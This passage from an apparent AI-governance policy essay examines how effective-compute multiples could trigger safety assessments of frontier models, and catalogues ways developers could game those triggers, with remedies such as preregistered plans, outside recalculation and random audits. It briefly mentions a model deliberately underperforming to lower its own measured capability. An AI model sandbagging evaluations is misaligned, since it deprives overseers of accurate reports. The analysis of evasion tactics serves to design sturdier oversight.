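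The comparison with Opus 4 is imperfect because Anthropic's doubt remained after serious testing, whereas a developer may be unable to place a model on the curve simply because it did too little work on its baseline. That weakens the developer's claim to a waiver, but it also means that models that can't be placed could be much more common than models like Opus 4, which would make full reassessment by default more burdensome.

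### A new baseline, a partial assessment or a deadline

Instead of going straight to a full assessment, the developer could train a new baseline with the new recipe. The new model then lies on the new curve by definition, at 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations. The developer still has to place the old model, but this needs no extrapolation because the old model is weaker. If the new recipe is twice as efficient, it matches the old model's score at 5 × 10²⁴ operations, and the multiple is 3.0x as before. A run of that size uses a third of the new model's compute. The method also works when the old recipe could never have reached the new model's score.

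A developer that changes the baseline can no longer compare new multiples directly with old ones. If the new recipe gains 25 points per tenfold increase in compute instead of 20, a model at 4x on the old curve is at only 3.0x on the new one. Gundlach and colleagues give a starker case, a series of ever larger models that all share one improvement, the use of many specialised sub-networks. The series gains about 63% a year in efficiency when measured against LSTMs, but nothing when measured against ordinary transformers, because its advantage over them stays at 2x. A policy that allows a change of baseline should require the higher of the two multiples wherever both exist.

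A new baseline also takes time, especially if the tests have to change. METR's replacement for its exhausted scale came on 20 November 2026, more than six months after the warning. At ninefold growth a year, effective compute more than triples in that time. The full title of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also warns that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, some of which call for judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. A scale that covers both coding and judgement is a better guide to what models can do, but it will also produce more cases like the 2x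 and 9x above.

The long end of such a scale is also uncertain. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks in its January collection, and relied on estimates for the others. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data with the uncertainty in the human times included. A systematic error as large as the spread between people moved individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, yet the doubling time of the trend changed by less than 10% in every variation. This is encouraging for a multiple, which also compares models, because errors shared by both models will mostly cancel. Errors that grow with task length would not cancel this way. For instance, if METR's stronger testers attempted the harder tasks, the trend itself would be wrong, and ErnestScribbler could not check this without more data.

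At some point a developer may do better to stop using the scale. A commenter on *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* expected that METR might soon be able to tell whether AI makes researchers ten times as productive, but not whether a model's time horizon exceeds 200 hours. The question about productivity is more directly related to the danger, and answering it doesn't require a baseline curve.

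A partial assessment is quicker. For the model at 2x on general science and 9x on biology, the developer could run only the biology part, which might take a week or two instead of a month. This makes sense if the anomaly is confined to one area and the danger levels are separate, but less so after a new kind of training, which could have improved almost anything. To keep developers from using partial assessments to avoid full ones, the policy should state which partial results require a full assessment, and should not let a partial assessment reset the multiple to 1.

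The developer could also get a deadline of, for example, 30 days to place the model, after which the full assessment begins. This avoids needless work when the problem is a faulty test or a missing baseline run. If the assessment takes another month, the model goes up to two months without a finding. In that time, effective compute grows by 1.4x at ninefold growth a year and 2.1x at 81-fold growth. Some deadline is necessary because Version 2.2's one-month target for a full assessment ran from the point at which a model reached 4x. If nobody can tell whether it has, the month never starts, and only the six-month limit would still apply. During the wait, the developer could apply stronger safeguards provisionally, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.

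### Assessing every release or by the calendar

If most models are off the curve, a policy could drop the multiple and require a full assessment of every major release. Nobody would have to train baseline models, choose weights or argue about what counts as off-curve. But the policy would have to define "major", or a developer could make large advances through a series of small releases without a full assessment. A model that the developer uses only internally would never trigger an assessment.

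The workload would also be heavy. Between 19 November 2025 and 10 April 2026, METR added measurements of four OpenAI models to its tracker: GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4. If each full assessment took a month, a team assessing models at that rate would be busy for four months out of five. METR's own evaluations are much narrower and still take at least one to two weeks, mostly because runs fail and staff have to check for cheating. METR lacks the capacity to measure every model, and at one point it listed GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 as recent models it had not measured.

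A calendar makes the workload predictable. The table compares it with a 4x trigger that works perfectly, for a developer whose models improve steadily.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Assessments a year with an exact 4x trigger | Growth between six-monthly assessments | Growth between three-monthly assessments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9-fold | 1.6 | 3.0x | 1.7x |
| 35-fold | 2.6 | 5.9x | 2.4x |
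| 81-fold | 3.2 | 9.0x | 3.0x |

Assessing every six months keeps growth in effective compute between assessments below 4x if annual growth is less than 16-fold. Assessing every three months does the same if annual growth is less than 256-fold. At ninefold annual growth, the three-month schedule requires two and a half times as many assessments as assessing at each 4x increase would, and Anthropic found that this pace crowded out thorough testing. At 81-fold growth it requires only a quarter more, so a developer that measures the increase avoids fewer assessments when progress is faster.

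Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic has mostly moved to a calendar, publishing risk reports regularly rather than with each new release. Each report covers the models in use on a date up to 30 days before publication, so that staff don't have to work in last-minute changes, and it may treat similar models together. This saves considerable work, but a calendar can miss a sudden jump in capability between two dates. The policy therefore makes an exception for significantly more capable models, and someone still has to compare models to apply it.

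Without the exception, a developer would not assess a jump until the next scheduled date. If Mythos Preview represented eight months of progress, a developer on a three-monthly schedule could have used a model at 4.3x for up to three months before starting to assess it, and for another month before getting the results.

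## How each rule can be gamed

A developer that wants to release a model without a month of testing also chooses the baseline recipe, the tests and the method for calculating the error. Most of these choices are matters of judgement, so a developer can lower the estimated multiple without stating anything false, or even without meaning to. If the estimate comes out at 4.2x, staff may recheck the questions, discard some faulty ones and arrive at 3.8x, whereas nobody would have rechecked an initial estimate of 3.8x.

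The evidence on how people use this freedom comes from other fields. Researchers who publish a new method usually want its gain to look large, while a developer facing a trigger wants the gain to look small. Studies of research papers therefore show how far a measurer's choices can move a result, but not which way an AI developer would move it. A developer can also have both incentives, because it will find it awkward to report a multiple of 1.5x to a regulator while telling customers that its new model is a huge advance.

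### Favourable tests and baselines

If a policy compares the trigger with the point estimate, a developer near the trigger can lower the estimate by choosing tests on which the new model has improved least. Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024), in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, measured how much the choice of datasets can change a ranking. They ran 13 forecasting methods on 13 datasets and ranked the methods on different subsets. With four well-chosen datasets, about as many as most studies in the field report, 46% of the methods could be ranked first and 77% in the top three.

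The 3.0x in the running example could come from a similar choice. Suppose a developer has twelve tests whose multiples centre on 4.6x, with a standard deviation of 0.42 in the logarithm. The four lowest would average about 3.0x. The developer could report only those four and call them a sensible selection, and readers could not tell that they were picked for their low results. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) shows the same problem in a public collection of datasets for classifying time series, by making a worthless method look good on twenty favourable datasets. It notes that an outsider cannot know whether researchers chose a subset before or after seeing the results.

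Staff can also narrow the gap between the scores when testing, by giving the old model better prompts and tools than it had before and spending less effort on the new one. On the example curve, raising the old model's score by 2.5 points lowers the multiple from 3.0x to 2.2x. A model could also lower its own multiple by deliberately underperforming, which the Frontier Model Forum lists among the explanations developers should rule out when a score is low.

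Baselines are just as easy to game. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed 76 papers that claimed to solve equations from fluid mechanics faster with machine learning than with standard methods. Of these, 60 (79%) used a weak baseline, such as a slow algorithm or one set to a needlessly high accuracy. McGreivy and Hakim then repeated ten of the comparisons with a stronger baseline, and the standard method outperformed machine learning in seven. They attributed most of this to researchers' freedom in designing comparisons and a general preference for positive results.

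The closest parallel to effective compute comes from a study of optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a network's parameters during training. Developers had claimed that new optimizers trained language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the usual choice. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tuned each optimizer carefully and compared them on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and the advantage shrank to about 1.1 times for the largest models. Many of the earlier claims had relied on a poorly tuned baseline. In one widely copied recipe, changing only the learning rate made training up to twice as fast.

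Suppose the developer in the running example retunes its baseline so that it needs half as much compute for any given score. The new model's effective compute falls from 3 × 10²⁵ to 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations. The old model's should fall too, from 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁴, which would leave the multiple at 3.0x. If the developer keeps the old figure for the old model, the multiple becomes 1.5x, which erases the factor of two that the better recipe contributed.

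Uneven tuning is harder to spot. Suppose the baseline series has two runs, at 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ operations, which would score 30 and 50 if both were well tuned. If the small run is tuned so badly that it wastes half its compute, it scores 24. The curve then appears to gain 26 points per tenfold increase in compute instead of 20, and the new model comes out at 2.3x. An honest team could make the same mistake, since people take more care over a large run than a small one.

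Measuring models before training ends can mislead in another way. Wen and colleagues found that the ranking of two optimizers can reverse near the end, when the learning rate falls. A developer that tests the new model before then and compares it with a finished old model will underestimate the multiple.

### Omissions from a published interval

When a policy requires only a published interval, the developer still makes the decision but has to make it look reasonable. The easiest way is to calculate the interval from random error alone. Suppose the running example also has a systematic error of about 0.40 in the logarithm, from the shape of the curve and the choice of tests. The total error is then 0.50, and the 95% interval that includes both kinds of error runs from 1.1x to 8.0x, while the published one runs from 1.7x to 5.4x. A developer can disclose the omission in boilerplate and still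 benefit from it, because officers and journalists will repeat the numbers without the disclosure.

The choice of curve can also stay hidden. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, fitted curves to four published series of training runs using the standard procedure, which starts from many guesses at the curve's constants, improves each one and keeps the best result. They then searched for other curves that matched the same runs at least as well. When extended to 300 times the compute of the largest run, these curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach a given loss.

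Few developers would extrapolate that far to estimate a multiple, so the spread would normally be much smaller. But a developer with several curves that fit equally well could publish the one with the lowest multiple, and nobody could object that it fits worse than the others. Mlodozeniec and Frei offer an algorithm that finds the full range of predictions from all curves within a chosen distance of the best fit. If developers had to report that range, they would gain nothing by picking a favourable curve. They could still argue about how close to the best fit a curve must be to count.

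### Understated error

Under an upper-bound rule, a developer gains as much by understating its error as by reducing it. In the running example, the standard error of 0.30 might consist of 0.15 from the test questions and 0.26 from scatter in the baseline runs. If the developer leaves out the baseline scatter, it reports a standard error of 0.15 and an upper bound of 3.8x, so it can skip the assessment. Any reported standard error below about 0.17 would also let it skip the assessment.

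If the true error is still 0.30, a developer who states 0.15 will miss 21% of the models that are truly at 4x, about four times the promised 5%. The minimum standard error of 0.20 suggested earlier would prevent this, since it puts the upper bound at 4.2x.

The table shows how several small changes would each affect the running example under the upper-bound rule with a 4x trigger.

| Change to the calculation | Estimate | Stated standard error | Upper bound |
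|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0x | 0.30 | 4.9x |
| Leave out the scatter in the baseline runs | 3.0x | 0.15 | 3.8x |
| Use an 80% bound instead of 95% | 3.0x | 0.30 | 3.9x |
| Tune the smaller baseline run badly | 2.3x | 0.30 | 3.8x |
| Give the old model better prompts and tools | 2.2x | 0.30 | 3.7x |
| Retune the baseline but keep the old model's figure | 1.5x | 0.30 | 2.5x |

Each change alone is enough to waive the assessment. A minimum standard error prevents only the change in the second row, because the others don't alter the stated error.

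### Repeating the measurement until it passes

A developer can also measure several times and report the most convenient result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documented this practice on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. The study covered 2 million of these comparisons across 243 models, from January 2024 to April 2025. The site let some companies test many versions privately and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4.

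To measure the advantage, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The difference is within the margin of error of about 20 points either way, so a company that may discard the worse score benefits from noise alone. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. The study's simulations are less reliable, since in one place it reports a gain of about 100 points from ten versions and in another a gain of about 50 points from twenty. Most of its authors worked for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, but it is hard to see how that could have affected the identical copies' scores.

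A developer that wants to avoid an assessment would keep the lowest result. The table assumes a true multiple of 4x, a standard error of 0.30 and fully independent measurements.

| Measurements taken | Typical lowest estimate | Chance of escaping a 4x trigger on the point estimate | Chance of escaping it on the 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0x | 50% | 5% |
| 3 | 3.1x | 88% | 14% |
| 5 | 2.8x | 97% | 23% |
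| 10 | 2.5x | over 99% | 40% |

In practice, repetitions usually share some baseline runs, which reduces the advantage. Averaging all ten results would be good practice. The only abuse is discarding nine, which an outsider who sees a single result can't detect.

### Stopping just below the line

A fixed margin, such as a trigger lowered to 3x, gives developers a known number to stay under. Spanish firms responded to a similar threshold in tax enforcement. Those that reported more than €6 million in revenue came under a tax unit with more resources for checking their transactions, and *Under the Radar* (Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez, 2018) found that firms clustered just below that line. An earlier version, *Heterogeneous responses to effective tax enforcement*, used the accounts of nearly all Spanish firms from 1999 to 2007 and estimated that firms in the cluster had cut their reported revenue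 by an average of €101,000, or 1.7%.

Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024), in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, found similar clusters among US listed companies, whose duties depend on the value of their publicly tradable shares. One threshold is $75 million, above which a company must hire an outside auditor to attest to its internal controls (Cato Institute, 2022). The clusters appeared in years when the rules were in force. Ewens and colleagues estimate that disclosure and governance rules cost the median listed company a total of 4.1% of its market value, which gives companies a strong incentive to stay small.

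Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez also found a stronger response in sectors where transactions leave more of a paper trail, and concluded that extra monitoring works better where there are records to check. By analogy, developers would have the most reason to stay below a trigger when the full assessment it leads to is thorough. A policy that makes assessments more thorough should therefore also make the trigger harder to evade.

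If the estimate is accurate, a developer that stops at 2.9x has limited its own model, and the trigger has done some good. But the developer can game the rule by making up the difference where nobody measures it. A model pretrained to 2.9x that gains another factor of 1.5 from post-training is past 4x. Even a plain count of operations leaves such gaps. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute, and that estimates usually include only the final pretraining run, not fine-tuning or earlier test runs.

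A regulator is unlikely to catch this behaviour by looking for clusters. The Spanish evidence came from the accounts of almost every firm in the country, whereas a handful of AI companies each produce a few models a year. A shift of 1.7% would also be too small to detect with a standard error of 0.30. The regulator would have to examine individual estimates, starting with those just below the threshold, such as the running example's 2.999x.

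### A narrow definition of "off-curve"

If off-curve models need a full assessment by default, a developer can save work by defining "off-curve" so that few models qualify. The new model in the running example is off the curve with a distance limit of 2.5 but on it with a limit of 3.5. The model at 2x on general science and 9x on biology fails the consistency check at the 95% level but passes at the 99% level, which allows one multiple to be up to 4.7 times the other.

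Developers could satisfy other conditions in name only. If the definition requires some baseline models to have gone through the same kind of post-training as the new one, a developer could put one tiny model through a brief version of it. A developer could also avoid measuring the multiple at all. According to the Frontier Model Forum, models that developers expect to remain well below the frontier typically skip dangerous-capability assessments after an early screening, so whoever makes that prediction decides whether anyone tries to place the model on the curve.

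The opposite strategy is to assess every model quickly and badly. Each full assessment resets the multiple to 1, so a perfunctory one is worse than none. Suppose a developer runs a perfunctory assessment at 2x and calls it full. The next one is due at 4x relative to that model, which is 8x relative to the last model that anyone examined properly. To prevent this, a policy can list the minimum contents of a full assessment and let the multiple reset only when someone outside the assessment team confirms that the assessment covered them all.

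### Why the last release is the wrong reference

If the policy compared each model with the last release, a developer could make the same gain without any assessment by releasing in small steps. The upper-bound rule doesn't prevent this, because with a standard error of 0.30, a 2x step will usually fall below the 2.4x waiver limit. The developer can keep the steps small by releasing an intermediate version whenever a planned model looks likely to reach the trigger.

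A developer can't benefit from taking small steps if it measures each new model directly against the last fully assessed one. If it multiplies the estimates from successive releases, their errors accumulate. Three steps with independent errors of 0.30 each give a total error of 0.52, and if the developer picked the lowest of several results at each step, that bias would accumulate too. The developer therefore has to keep the assessed model working, and keep a record of how it was tested, until the next full assessment. A company that has deleted the old model, or can no longer run it with the same tools, should have to treat the new model as off-curve.

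### Fixing the method in advance

Most of these tricks depend on seeing the result before choosing the method. A developer can give up that advantage by filing its plan with a regulator before it tests the new model. The plan should name the baseline runs and how much effort went into tuning each, the tests and their weights, the conditions for both models, the fitting program, the confidence level and the number of measurements. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* warns that without thresholds set in advance, safety decisions may become ad hoc. The same risk arises if developers don't set in advance how they will decide whether a model has reached a threshold.

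Some developers already write down their scoring criteria and statistical plans before a dangerous-capability assessment, according to a Frontier Model Forum report. The Forum says this protects against fishing for results but can be undesirable, because staff often discover faults in a test only while running it. This objection is fair, so a policy could let the developer correct the fault as long as it reports the multiple under both the original and the corrected plan. The higher figure would count unless an outside reviewer agreed that the original plan was wrong. Faulty tests would then cause some needless assessments, but developers would have a reason to check their tests before the deadline.

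Committing to a plan in advance does not help if the developer can guess the result. A team that knows its new training data are rich in biology can commit early to giving biology little weight. The regulator could set the weights itself, or require the plan before the developer chooses the new training recipe. A longer list of tests also leaves the developer less room for choice. When Roque and colleagues increased the number of datasets from three to six, the risk of naming the wrong method as best fell by about 40%.

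### Recalculation by outsiders

Understating the standard error is the easiest abuse for an outsider to correct. Besiroglu and colleagues corrected the Chinchilla confidence interval from a published chart, and Sun and Xiao confirmed the correction without accusing anyone. A regulator could likewise replace a wrong standard error without proving that anyone meant to mislead.

To recalculate a multiple properly, an outsider needs both models' answers to every question, the settings and final losses of all baseline runs, including discarded ones, and the analysis code. Wen and colleagues published their code and training records, so this much disclosure is possible, though a company would probably insist on confidentiality. The outsider could then quickly try other curves and weights and recompute the error.

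The files may not show that a baseline run was badly tuned. If they don't, someone has to build a better baseline to find out, which may be getting easier. In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, Ellington (2026) had a language model write simple baselines for 36 prediction tasks from papers in leading scientific journals. The baselines closed a median of 95.5% of the gap between a trivial prediction and the published deep-learning model, and in 12 studies the median baseline did at least as well as the published model. These tasks are far smaller than pretraining a language model, but an auditor who suspected the run at 10²⁴ operations in the running example could have it repeated with better settings using about 7% of the new model's compute.

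Outside evaluators often see much less than this, and Charnock and colleagues report that their access sometimes lasts only a week. Someone with access only to a finished model can check the new model's score but not the slope of the baseline curve. A promise or a law that brings in outside evaluators will therefore do little to help check the multiple unless it also gives them the baseline runs and the abandoned measurements. Evaluators who work inside the company would be more likely to hear about the abandoned measurements.

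Raw compute is easier to verify. Erben and colleagues point out that third parties such as cloud providers could confirm how much a developer used without seeing proprietary information. They also discuss checking one method of estimation against another, protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters for undeclared training runs. In the running example, these measures could confirm that raw compute rose by a factor of 1.5, but they could not reveal the factor of 2 from the better recipe. Whistleblowers and cluster records might well expose a baseline run that the developer left out of its files, though.

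### Missing data and random audits

A developer benefits from losing inconvenient data unless the policy penalizes the loss. One way to do this is to treat a model as having reached the trigger whenever a test result or baseline run listed in the plan is missing. Erben and colleagues recommend a similar default for raw compute: they would count all computation that directly contributes to a deployed model's parameters unless a clear criterion excludes it. However, an accidental computer failure could then lead to a month of testing. The developer should be able to avoid that by repeating the lost measurement while an outsider watches to make sure it doesn't keep retrying for a better number.

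Recalculating every estimate may be too much work for a small regulator, which could instead audit a random share. Suppose it audits one waiver in five, and an audit detects manipulation half the time. A developer that manipulates an estimate then has a 10% chance of being caught, so to deter manipulation, the penalty has to exceed ten times what the developer saves by skipping the assessment. Those savings include the value of an earlier release, which could be far more than the cost of testing. If regulators can't impose penalties that large, they need to audit more often or get better data.

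An audit could also consist of a full assessment of one model, chosen at random from those whose assessments the developer had waived. For the company with seven routine updates a year, this would add about a month of work. Each model would have only a one-in-seven chance of being picked, but the audit would test whether the waiver was justified, and it could reveal errors in the multiple that recalculating from the developer's own files could not. The regulator should pick the model after the developer has submitted its estimates, so that the developer cannot know in advance which ones will be checked.
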